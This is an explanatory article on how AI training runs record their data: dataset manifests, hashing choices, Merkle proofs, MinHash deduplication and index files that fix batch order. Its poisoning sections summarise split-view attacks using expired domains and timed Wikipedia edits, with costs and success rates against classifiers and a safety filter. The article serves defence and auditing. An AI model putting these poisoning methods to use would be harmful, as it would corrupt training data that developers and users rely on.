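# Data ordering logs and hashed dataset manifests for AI training runs

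## What the data records of a training run contain

To train a large language model, a program feeds it a small portion of a very large collection of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next piece of text, and adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. The program then repeats this step with another portion. Data records are the files that describe this text. The two most important are the dataset manifest, which lists every document available to the run and identifies each by a hash of its content, and the ordering log, which lists the documents that reached the model at each step.

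Such records have three main uses. If somebody has planted text in the training set to change how the model behaves (poisoning), the records can help an investigator find the planted documents and when they appeared in training. They can show whether a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data (contamination), in which case a high score may reflect recall. They are also the starting point for training-data attribution, the attempt to estimate how much particular examples contributed to a particular output. The drawbacks are that the records take up storage and reveal information about the data mixture, meaning the sources a developer trains on and the share of training each source gets.

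### From a web page to a weight update

OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights from the company Gensyn, is a convenient example because *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly every stage of its data path. Two thirds of the model's training text came from DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web pages from which Gensyn took 240 million pages. Suppose one of those pages is about beekeeping.

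A crawler fetched the beekeeping page, and other software extracted the plain text. That text is a document, meaning one unit of source data before anyone cuts it into training sequences. The DCLM-Baseline team applied rule-of-thumb quality filters, removed duplicates and ran a classifier that scores quality, and the page passed every step. Gensyn did very little further filtering and did not look for near-duplicates between DCLM-Baseline and Gensyn's second web source, FineWeb-Edu, so the page may well be in the collection twice in slightly different forms.

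Next, a tokeniser turns the text into a list of integers called tokens, each standing for a common fragment of text. OPEN-1B's tokeniser has a vocabulary of 128,256 fragments, and the average DCLM-Baseline page is 1,252 tokens long.

The next step shuffles the collection, which is stored in large files called shards. A random-number generator, started from a fixed number called the seed (42 in this run), picks the source that supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the order of the shards within each source and the documents within each shard. Anyone who starts the same generators from the same seed gets the same results.

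The model takes input of a fixed length, but web pages vary in length, so the loading program has to pack them. It joins the shuffled documents end to end, puts a separator token after each, and slices the stream into packed sequences of 4,096 tokens, plus one extra so that the model has a token to predict after the last one. About three documents of average length fit into one sequence, and the beekeeping page may straddle two. OPEN-1B also lets the model use earlier tokens across a document boundary, so it predicts the opening of the beekeeping page partly from the unrelated text before it.

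Other projects pack differently, which matters when someone later tries to establish what a model was trained on. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the manual of a training library from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes the same join-and-slice method and an alternative that fits whole documents into sequences with as little padding as possible. Under one setting of that alternative, the program discards whatever part of a long document does not fit, so a document can enter training without its ending. The shuffle may also come before or after packing. The software used in *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, shuffles documents before packing them, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. For this reason, the paper uses the term "batch composition" instead of "data order".

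A batch is the set of sequences behind one update of the model's weights, and a step is that update. For most of the OPEN-1B run a batch held 1,152 sequences, or 4.7 million tokens, which is roughly 3,500 documents of average length. The work was spread over 48 graphics processors. Each handled four sequences at a time, a portion known as a microbatch, and went through six microbatches per step (48 × 4 × 6 = 1,152). For every microbatch the program computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight moved slightly. It then combines the gradients and changes the weights once. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write the basic form of the update as

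θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss (the measure of prediction error) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The beekeeping page enters this formula as a small part of one batch, and its effect depends on the weights as they stood at that moment, hence on everything that came earlier. OPEN-1B's optimiser, AdamW, also keeps running averages of past gradients, so the page goes on nudging the weights for some steps after its own. The whole run took 80,957 steps. Every 100 steps Gensyn kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which in many projects includes the optimiser's running averages.

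### Manifest, computed order and ordering log

A hash function turns a string of bytes of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same bytes always give the same value. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, any change to the input gives a value that looks unrelated. For example, the value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, or to recover an input from its value except by guessing inputs and hashing each guess. A content hash of 32 bytes can therefore identify a document of any size. But a hash covers only the bytes given to the function. The training library MaxText, for instance, computes a SHA-256 fingerprint from some settings, the file paths and the number of tokens in each file, so that a restarted run does not silently continue with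 different batches. If someone replaced the text in a file with other text of the same token length, that fingerprint would stay the same.

The dataset manifest records a content hash and metadata for each document available to a training run, but not which documents the run used. OPEN-1B had 450.5 billion tokens available and stopped training at 400 billion, so roughly 37 million of its 332 million documents were never used.

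An outsider can work out which documents the run should have consumed by recalculating their order from the seed, the settings, the manifest and the data-loading code. This computed order matches the actual one if the code has not changed and nothing unplanned happened during the run. Keeping what is needed to recalculate it takes almost no extra storage, since a seed is a single number and the developer needs the code anyway.

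Large runs seldom go to plan. When the loss ran out of control, the trainers of BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, rewound to an earlier point and skipped the sequences that seemed to be at fault. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that this left small, undocumented differences in the data used to train the various BLOOM models and in its order. OPEN-1B had a milder version of the problem. Its training program skipped five updates whenever the gradient grew abnormally large, which happened twice. The batches for those ten steps, about 47 million tokens, count towards the 400 billion but did not change the weights. Anyone who recomputed the order from only the seed and the manifests would list those documents as ordinary training data.

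These differences matter to anyone who uses the computed order as evidence. Lesci and colleagues, for example, estimate how strongly a Pythia model memorised a batch by comparing the model's performance on that batch just before the step that used it with its performance at later checkpoints. They then subtract the change in performance on text that the model never trained on. If the computed order puts the batch at the wrong step, they take the first measurement at the wrong point in training.

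An ordering log is meant to close this gap by recording, during the run, the documents or sequences actually delivered at each step. When a run crashes and resumes from an older checkpoint, some steps happen twice, so a usable log has to mark the abandoned attempts. OPEN-1B's run came in seven segments for reasons like this. Even a perfect log of deliveries doesn't show which sequences the model learned from. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes a filter, on by default, that sets the loss to zero for sequences in which the same short string of tokens recurs 32 times or more. The program still delivers these sequences, but they contribute nothing to the update.

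### Why the manifest alone does not fix the model

In a simple example, a manifest lists three documents, A, B and C, and a model has a single weight that starts at 0. The target value for the weight is 8 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C. The loss is half the squared distance between the weight and the current document's target, each batch holds one document, and the learning rate is 0.5. The update formula then moves the weight halfway towards the current document's target at every step.

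| Documents consumed, in order | Weight after each step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 2, 3 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 2, 1, 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A, A, B, C | 4, 6, 3, 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A, B | 4, 2 | 2 |

All four runs have the same manifest, with the same hashes, but produce four different models. The second run reverses the document order, the third repeats a document and the fourth omits one.

The toy example exaggerates the effect because its learning rate of 0.5 lets the latest document dominate, whereas a real run takes far smaller steps over millions of documents. The effect still occurs at scale. According to Ai2's *OLMo* repository, the institute ran the second training stage of its OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights three times, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different order. Ai2 then averaged the three different sets of weights this produced into the final model.

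It is less clear how much order matters for any particular behaviour. Biderman and colleagues concluded that a sequence's position in training does not affect the chance that a Pythia model memorises it. Lesci and colleagues studied the same family of models and found that position matters considerably. Both could be right, because the first group counted memorised sequences, while the second estimated how much training on a batch raised the probability that the model gives to that batch's text. Neither result changes the fact that the exact weights depend on the exact sequence of batches.

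### Who publishes which record

Publishing data order goes back at least to *tr1-13B-data*, a repository from BigScience, the open research collaboration that later trained BLOOM. On 21 September 2021 a member uploaded the shuffled index files for an English model with 13 billion weights. The training software had generated these files when the run first started, so in the terms used above they are a saved computed order rather than a log.

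Biderman and colleagues designed the Pythia models, released in 2023, around a fixed data order. They trained sixteen models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, eight on a public collection called the Pile and eight on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model got the same data in the same order. A researcher who compares a small model with a large one can thus rule out a difference in data, and can link each of the 154 checkpoints per model to the text that preceded it. The release includes a script that rebuilds any batch, which is useful because a researcher can't tell from a document's presence in the collection whether a run used it once, twice or not at all. The Pile holds 334 billion tokens and each run used 300 billion, so some documents were never used. The deduplicated copy holds only 207 billion, so a little under half of it was used a second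 time.

Ai2 followed in 2024. *OLMo* (2024) lists released tools to reproduce the full data order and to inspect what the model saw at each step, and Ai2 published an order file for each epoch, or complete pass through the data. Ai2's later releases rely more on the computed order. For OLMo 2, Ai2 links to the training-data files and to the settings for each stage, including the seeds. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) release both the data pools (9 trillion cleaned tokens for the main stage) and the data mixes, which are the tokens used for training. The list of artifacts on the paper's front page includes data, code, model checkpoints and training logs, but no separate order file. MaxText refers to an Ai2 manifest for the Olmo 3 mix, which lists paths to token files, a much coarser unit than a document.

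Model averaging complicates the record further. In the middle stage of training the larger Olmo 3 model, Ai2 did two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each and then merged the resulting models, so a full record of the training has to include both data orders and the merge.

Johns Hopkins University took another approach with its Ettin family of models and published the ordered text itself. JHU CLSP's *Ettin Training Data Order* lists the token IDs of each sequence with a step number, across about 2 trillion tokens. It has no field for the source document, so tracing a sequence back to a web page requires a search. According to the dataset card, the listed steps do not match the real batches exactly, because the models' batch sizes increased at different rates early in training. The set of data between one checkpoint and the next, a span of 8.5 billion tokens, is exact.

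OPEN-1B also computes its data order. Donaghy and colleagues define the stream of sequences as a function of the seed and the manifests, independent of the number of machines, and they supply software that lets an auditor repeat a single training step.

| Project | Data | Order | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Tokenised Pile, with and without near-duplicates | Script that rebuilds each batch | Biderman and colleagues |
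| OLMo (2024) | Full training corpus | Order file per epoch | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 | Training-data files | Seeds and settings | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 | Pools and mixes | No order file in the front-page list | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Ettin | Token sequences | By step, exact only between checkpoints | JHU CLSP |
| OPEN-1B | Full training dataset | Computed from seed and manifests | Donaghy and colleagues |

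Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus are usually grouped with these projects. Ettinger and colleagues class both as fully open and say they release data from the whole course of training. Donaghy and colleagues also count both among the projects that publish their data and recipe. These descriptions come from other developers and don't establish whether an outsider could recover the contents of a given batch from either project's releases.

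Commercial developers disclose far less, according to Donaghy and colleagues. They put the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models in a closed tier, where users cannot learn how training proceeded. The developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM release downloadable weights and discuss some of the data, but treat the rest as proprietary. Gensyn has an interest in drawing this contrast, since it presents OPEN-1B as the first of a more transparent tier. Closed developers may still keep detailed ordering logs for their own engineers, who need to restart crashed runs.

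## Hashing the documents into a manifest

The beekeeping page takes at least four forms on its way into the OPEN-1B run: the saved HTML file, the extracted text, the filtered text and the tokens. Each form has its own hash, so whoever makes the manifest has to decide which of the hashes to record.

### Which version of a document to hash

A hash of the raw file is the easiest for an outsider to check, because it doesn't depend on extraction software. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-Baseline, reports that the dataset's text was extracted from the archive files of Common Crawl, a public collection of web crawls, using a program called resiliparse. Anyone can fetch the saved page from Common Crawl and hash it. But the raw file doesn't determine what text the model saw, since another extractor would keep different menus, captions and comments.

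A hash of the extracted text finds copies that a hash of the raw file misses. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 122 million documents from 26 crawls of German university websites. They had 15.0 million PDF files, no two of them byte-identical. Of these, 13.0 million gave usable text, and 2.4 million of those texts exactly duplicated the text of another file.

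The filtered text is what the developer decided to train on, and the tokens are closest to what the model received. But a hash of the tokens changes with the tokeniser, so two developers who trained on the same page with different tokenisers could not discover the overlap by comparing token hashes.

Whichever form the developer picks, two hashes match only if the inputs are identical. The SHA-256 value of "hello world" begins b94d27b9. Without the space it begins 936a185c, and with a line break added at the end it begins a948904f. Web pages often change in small ways, and Idahl and colleagues point out that a new date or footer is enough to break an exact match.

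One partial remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that everybody applies to the text before hashing it. The rules might fix the character encoding, use one kind of line ending and reduce every run of spaces to a single space. Idahl and colleagues encode the text as UTF-8 for their document identifiers and change nothing else. When they compare their collection with other datasets, they also convert the text to lower case, remove punctuation and accents, and standardise numbers and spaces. Changing the text more produces more matches, but the hash then identifies less exactly what the model read. In Python, for example, indentation affects what a program does, so reducing runs of spaces can give two different programs the same hash. A manifest can hold two hashes for each document, one of heavily standardised text for searching and one of text changed little or not at all for proof.

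The better remedy is to record a hash at every stage and link them.

| Stage | What the hash covers | What to keep with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw file | The HTML or PDF as the crawler saved it | Archive file, position in it, time of capture |
| Extracted text | Plain text in a stated encoding | Extractor, version and settings |
| Filtered text | Text after cleaning and filtering | Version of the filter code, rules that applied |
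| Tokens | The integers in a stated byte format | Hash of the tokeniser's files |

Suppose an investigator has the saved HTML of the beekeeping page, but the manifest lists only hashes of filtered text. Hashing the HTML gives no match, even though the run used the page. With linked hashes, the investigator can look up the raw hash and follow the links to the token hash, which an ordering log can refer to. The investigator can also run the named extractor on the HTML and check that it produces the recorded text. The links must allow several raw files to lead to one text, because deduplication merges copies.

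An auditor can check a step by rerunning it only if the step gives the same result each time. Idahl and colleagues extracted text from their PDFs with a text-recognition neural network, whose output can vary with the hardware and with how the software groups the pages. They later downloaded PDFs again, and the program reproduced the stored text for only 36% of the files that were identical to the archived ones. For such a step, the developer has to keep the output, and an auditor has to trust the developer's claim that this exact text came from that file.

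*Trainwreck* (2023), a study of an attack on image classifiers, recommends hashing files with SHA-256 or SHA-512 rather than the older MD5, on the grounds that an attacker might add bytes to a poisoned file until its MD5 value matches the original's. The known practical attacks on MD5 only work if the attacker creates both files. That is still a problem when the attacker runs the website that supplied the harmless version.

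Shortening a hash also weakens it. Idahl and colleagues keep only the first 128 of SHA-256's 256 bits. The chance that any two of n different documents share a b-bit value by accident is roughly n²/2ᵇ⁺¹, or about 2 in 10²³ for their 122 million documents. But someone trying to produce two documents with the same value needs around 2⁶⁴ attempts instead of 2¹²⁸, which is a lot of computation, though no longer infeasible.

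### What else to record about each document

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a list of questions for people who publish datasets, asks whether a dataset depends on outside resources such as websites. If it does, its makers should state whether those resources will stay the same, whether an archived copy exists and what licences or fees apply. A manifest can record the answers for each document.

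The first item to keep is each document's source, but a web address alone is a poor record of it. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that the most common "address" in LAION-2B-en, the English part of a large image dataset, was the word "UNLIKELY", which appeared 33,142 times, probably because of a parsing error. The paper also found identical images at different addresses. A manifest for web text should therefore also name the archive file that holds the page.

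The date of capture matters because one address can serve different text at different times. Idahl and colleagues keep one copy of each text with a summary of the crawls, addresses and times at which it appeared. They also link it to other versions from the same address. If they had kept only one address per text, someone checking whether the data included a particular website could have missed it.

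The manifest should record each document's own licence. Idahl and colleagues release their index under a Creative Commons licence that lets people reuse it with credit, but this licence doesn't cover the pages the index points to. For many web pages, the accurate entry would be "unknown".

The filter version records which rules the document passed, so if a filter turns out to be faulty, the developer can list every document that went through it. The token count measures how much the document contributes to the data mixture. The count depends on the tokeniser, so the manifest needs to name the tokeniser beside it. Idahl and colleagues store counts from two tokenisers for this reason.

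A developer can hash this whole row so that nobody can later change a licence or date without detection. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a commitment of this kind, covering sources, preprocessing and licences. The row also needs a canonical form, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of the fields in its own records before hashing them.

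### A Merkle tree over four documents

A manifest may have hundreds of millions of rows, and an auditor may want to check just one. A Merkle tree makes this possible by combining the hashes in pairs until only one is left, the Merkle root.

In an example simple enough to do by hand, each hash is a number from 0 to 99. To combine two hashes, we multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Four documents, A to D, have the hashes 14, 36, 52 and 90.

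| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 3 × 14 + 7 × 36 = 294 | 94 |
| CD | 3 × 52 + 7 × 90 = 786 | 86 |
| Root | 3 × 94 + 7 × 86 = 884 | 84 |

The developer publishes the root, 84. Later, an auditor who holds document C asks for proof that C is in the manifest. The developer sends two numbers: 90, which is the hash of C's neighbour D, and 94, the value of the other half of the tree. The auditor hashes C to get 52, combines 52 with 90 to get 86, and combines 94 with 86 to get 84. This matches the published root, so C is in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof, and the auditor learns nothing from it about A, B and D except hashes. If someone had altered C so that its hash was 53, the same steps would give 89 and then 5, and the check would fail.

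Anyone could forge this toy proof because there are only a hundred possible hash values. A real tree joins the two hashes end to end and applies SHA-256 to the result, so forging a proof would require finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. The proof stays short because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. A proof for one of OPEN-1B's 332 million documents would take 29 hashes.

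When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues copy the last one to make a pair, so the lists A, B, C and A, B, C, C have the same root. Recording the number of documents distinguishes the two lists. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) includes this number in the tree and pairs each document's hash with its item number, so an ordering log can refer to documents by number.

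In Berghoff's scheme, the developer digitally signs the root so that an outsider can confirm where it came from and the developer can't replace it unnoticed. Publishing the signed root before training commits the developer to the whole manifest. Berghoff cautions that the hashes only fix which data the developer listed, so somebody still has to examine the data for poisoned examples.

Proving that a document is absent is harder. Suppose the auditor has a document with the hash 40 and wants to check that it isn't in the manifest. If the leaves (the hashes at the bottom of the tree) are in no particular order, 40 could be anywhere, and the developer would have to reveal all of them. In the example they are in ascending order, so 40 would have to come between 36 and 52. The developer gives inclusion proofs for B and C. The left and right turns on the path from each leaf to the root show that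 B is second and C is third, so there can't be anything between them. For a hash below the lowest or above the highest, one proof is enough if the number of documents is fixed.

This works only if the whole list is in order. A developer who hid 40 after 90 could still show that 36 and 52 are neighbours, so somebody has to check the order of the full list of hashes once. Even a valid absence proof covers only one exact string. The same text with an extra space has a different hash, and so a different place in the list.

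### Finding near-duplicates

To find a page that has changed slightly, software has to compare the contents of the documents. A common method cuts each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words, often five words long. The Jaccard similarity of two documents with shingle sets A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles they have in total. "Bees leave the hive when the sun rises" has four five-word shingles. If "sets" replaces "rises", only the last shingle changes. The two sentences share three shingles out of five, so their similarity is 0.6, while their SHA-256 values have no visible relation.

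Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long, so large projects use MinHash. The program hashes every shingle in a document and keeps the smallest value. It repeats this with many hash functions, and the list of smallest values is the document's signature. For each hash function, every shingle in two documents' combined set is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the documents' smallest values match only when both contain that shingle. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity.

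Idahl and colleagues use 112 values per document in 14 bands of eight, and treat two documents as a possible match when all eight values agree in at least one band. If the similarity is s, a given band agrees with probability s⁸ and all 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the method matches a pair of documents is about 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8, so it misses some similar pairs and matches some less similar ones. Idahl and colleagues checked samples of the matches between the German part of their collection and other German datasets, excluding texts that were identical after standardising. Depending on the comparison, 19% to 67% of the sampled pairs had a true similarity of at least 0.8.

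A manifest with signatures could reveal a second, slightly different copy of the beekeeping page in FineWeb-Edu, which exact hashes would miss. But a matching signature can't confirm that a document is unaltered, because changing one sentence in a long page, even the most important one, leaves most of the signature the same.

### When the developer publishes only a list

Copyright, privacy and storage costs often stop a developer from publishing the documents. Idahl and colleagues release an index that identifies each document by its hash. They leave out the text because European law is unsettled on whether they may redistribute it.

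A hash can verify a copy of a document but can't restore a lost one, because its 32 bytes hold almost none of the content. Anyone who has a document can look for its hash in the manifest, unless the developer has mixed a secret value into each hash to prevent this.

LAION-5B, the best-known dataset of this kind, pairs the web addresses of images with captions taken from the pages where the images appeared. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a program called img2dataset that downloads the images, and estimates that ten machines can fetch all five billion in a week. A record that only names "LAION" doesn't identify the data, because everyone who uses the list makes a separate copy at a different time, and the list itself has changed. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the organisation behind LAION-5B released a cleaned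 version with about 5.5 billion pairs after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

DataComp, a later image collection, also provides addresses instead of images, but adds a SHA-256 hash for each sample. The metadata list in *DataComp* (2023) describes the hash as a "safeguard for data poisoning". DataComp's download settings automatically blur faces, which changes the image file, so anyone comparing hashes has to know whether they cover the image before or after blurring.

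The Stack v2, a collection of source code for training models, has a better fallback. Its published list gives identifiers from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of publicly available source code. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) gives the example of an identifier beginning swh:1:cnt:94a9ed02, which refers to a file containing the text of a common software licence. The last part of the identifier is a SHA-1 hash of the file's content and some metadata. SHA-1 is weaker than SHA-256, and researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

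*From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes how the Software Heritage archive extends the Merkle tree to five levels, from single files through folders and revisions to releases and snapshots of whole projects. A folder's identifier therefore fixes every file in it. Because the archive keeps the files, the identifier can also be used to retrieve them, even if the original website has closed. But the hash alone doesn't guarantee retrieval. Anyone can compute a valid identifier for a file without using the archive, and as *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment* (2024) notes, this doesn't mean that Software Heritage ever stored the file.

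### Poisoning a page after the list is made

A list of links has a security problem, because the owner of a web address can change what it serves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied an attack they call split-view poisoning. The dataset's maker sees a harmless image and lists its address. Later the domain name expires, an attacker buys it, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives whatever the attacker puts at that address.

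In May and August 2022, the team looked up every domain name in ten image datasets from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all the lookups failed, then checked whether anyone could buy it. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M. The share tended to be higher in older datasets, and it was 6.48% in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable, because links can expire while its makers are still collecting them. COYO-700M came out during the study after nearly a year of collection, and on the day of its release 1,000 dollars would have bought control of about 0.1% of its images.

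To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. To separate dataset users from ordinary web crawlers, they counted requests from an IP address as a download only if the address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains and at least half of its requests there were for those images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

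They also trained an image classifier on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images whose domains were for sale, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The classifier gave a chosen image the intended wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker could not change the captions, so they picked images whose existing captions suited the purpose.

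The defence is to add a hash of each image to the list. The maker records h = H(x) for the image x, and a downloader who receives x′ computes H(x′) and discards the image if the hashes differ. This stops the attack completely if the maker computed the hash before the attacker took over. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, have since added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to img2dataset. LAION-5B already came with hashes, but they covered the text of the address and caption, so a swapped image would have passed.

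People also have to check the hashes. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes before the study. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes.

The main drawback of the defence is that it discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues had the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but 1.8 million of those (62%) had a different hash. A downloader that rejected every mismatch would have kept the other 1.1 million, a third of the dataset. Nearly all of the mismatches were probably false alarms, caused by websites resizing images or saving them in another format. The team searched the dataset for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one,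 owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. The search covered only domains with more than ten images, so it could have missed a small attack.

A perceptual hash gives similar values to images that look alike, which would avoid most false alarms. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as a defence, because an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. MinHash signatures for text have the same weakness.

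An exact hash also gives no protection against content that was poisoned before the maker recorded it, because the poisoned content will match its hash. Carlini and colleagues show how this could happen with Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of its English articles twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour, and make a harmful edit just before. Editors may soon reverse the edit, but the published copy keeps it. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English articles in a copy this way if Wikipedia didn't block the account. They suggest copying the articles in random order, or holding the copy back for a day or so and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time.

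### How quickly listed pages disappear

Even without an attacker, the files behind a list of links change or disappear over time. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) is about testing whether an image was in a model's training set. Its experiments used LAION-5B, which supplied the training images for the Stable Diffusion image generator, and about 10% of the links were dead. The paper notes that some listed images may not have been in the training set, because they could have changed or vanished before the model's developers downloaded them.

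The starting point is clearer for DataComp, because its makers had downloaded every image by March 2023. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that 2.7 million of the 12.8 million links in the smallest version failed in April 2025. About 1.5 million were to websites that no longer existed, and the other 1.2 million were to websites that still served other images from the list. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) and *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) give similar figures for larger parts of the collection.

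| Links | Collected | Tried again | Still downloadable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | By 2018 | 2023 | 88% | Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-5B | By 2022 | By 2023 | About 90% | *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* |
| DataComp, 12.8 million | By March 2023 | April 2025 | 79% | *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* |
| DataComp, 128 million | By March 2023 | By November 2025 | 77% | *How Do Data Owners Say No?* |
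| DataComp, 372 million | By March 2023 | By April 2026 | 76% | *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* |
| German university web pages | 2012 to 2025 | August 2026 | 36% | Idahl and colleagues |
| German university PDFs | 2012 to 2025 | August 2026 | 40% | Idahl and colleagues |

The three DataComp figures are weak evidence that losses slow after the first two years, because they come from different samples and download settings. They also count any successful download, whether or not the image is the original.

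The German figures are lower partly because many of the links are old. Only 19% of the web pages from the February 2013 crawl were still available, compared with 75% of those from June 2025. The figures are also lower because the download program follows each website's current instructions to crawlers, so it skipped 21% of the pages. Some of those pages may still be online, and an auditor could perhaps retrieve them with the owner's permission.

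Idahl and colleagues also compared the downloaded text with the archived text. It was identical for only 5% of all the listed web pages and 8% of all the listed PDFs. Counting texts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 as matches raises the shares to about 9% and 25%. The gap for PDFs comes largely from the text-recognition step. More than half of the downloaded PDFs were byte-for-byte identical to the archived files, so all of them would have matched a manifest of raw file hashes, but the text hashes differed for nearly two thirds of them.

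A developer who wants outsiders to be able to check the data years later must therefore keep a copy of the documents or make sure that an archive does. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose makers store the images themselves, which they can do because the images are in the public domain. Idahl and colleagues keep the full text of their collection private but say they may give named researchers temporary access for replication studies.

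## Recording which documents entered which batch

A manifest lists the documents that a run could use. An outsider can find out which of them a particular update used by recalculating the order afterwards or by reading a log that the training program wrote during the run.

Recalculation can produce the batch for any step on demand, but it depends on old software, because a new version of a random-number library may turn the same seed into a different shuffle. Many developers therefore save the shuffled order in index files when the run starts. These files survive a software change, but they record only the planned order. They don't show whether a batch arrived out of turn or a crash sent the program back to an earlier step. Only a log written during the run can capture such events. The log takes up more storage, and the code that writes it may have bugs.

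### How index files fix the order

The *datasets package* manual for Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models, describes three arrays that together fix the order of the data. The document index lists the documents in shuffled order. The sample index marks where each packed sequence starts in that list, and the shuffle index puts the packed sequences into a new random order.

Suppose a collection has five documents, numbered 0 to 4, with lengths of 3, 5, 2, 4 and 6 tokens, and each packed sequence holds five tokens. The shuffled document index is 3, 0, 4, 2, 1. The documents, joined end to end in that order, contain 20 tokens and fill four sequences. Each starting point below gives a position in the document index and a token position within the document listed there, both counted from 0.

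| Sequence | Starting point | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | All of document 3, first token of document 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | Last two tokens of document 0, first three of document 4 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | Last three tokens of document 4, all of document 2 |
| 3 | (4, 0) | All of document 1 |

If the shuffle index is 2, 0, 3, 1 and each batch holds two sequences, step 0 uses sequences 2 and 0, and step 1 uses sequences 3 and 1. The model therefore trains on the end of document 4 one step before its beginning. Document 0 also enters both steps, so a record with one step number per document would be wrong for two of the five documents.

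An investigator can use the arrays to trace a place in a batch back to its documents, or a document forward to the batches that used it. To see what was in the last place of step 1, which is place 3 overall, the investigator reads entry 3 of the shuffle index and finds sequence 1. The sample index shows that this sequence runs from (1, 1) to (2, 3), and the document index shows that places 1 and 2 belong to documents 0 and 4. To trace document 4 instead, the investigator finds it at place 2 of the document index, sees that sequences 1 and 2 overlap it, and looks up their places in the shuffle index.

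The arrays are harder to read when a run needs several passes over the collection, because Megatron can shuffle the passes together. In NVIDIA's example of five documents and three passes, document 8 takes the first two places before document 5 appears. For a mixture of collections, Megatron adds two arrays that record which collection supplies each sequence and the sequence's number within that collection. It always draws from the collection furthest from its intended share. With shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, the first four sequences come from collections 0, 1, 2 and 0.

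*Pile Preshuffled Seeds* contains ten sets of Megatron-style index files, which set the data order for the *PolyPythias* runs. A researcher can change the order by switching to another set, without changing the tokens. The filenames contain the base seed, 1234, but not the set number, so the name of a file copied out of its folder doesn't show which order it holds. The files cover 147,164,160 sequences, but a run of 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences each uses only 146,432,000. The run never reaches the last 732,160 sequences, which would fill another 715 steps.

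OLMo-core, Ai2's training library, needs only one array because it packs the documents before shuffling. *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader* shows that the library numbers the packed sequences, shuffles the numbers and saves them in a file of "global indices". It leaves out any numbers at the end that don't fill a batch and splits the rest into rows, one for each step. If the shuffled list is 6, 2, 7, 0, 4, 1, 5, 3 and a batch holds four sequences, step 0 uses sequences 6, 2, 7 and 0.

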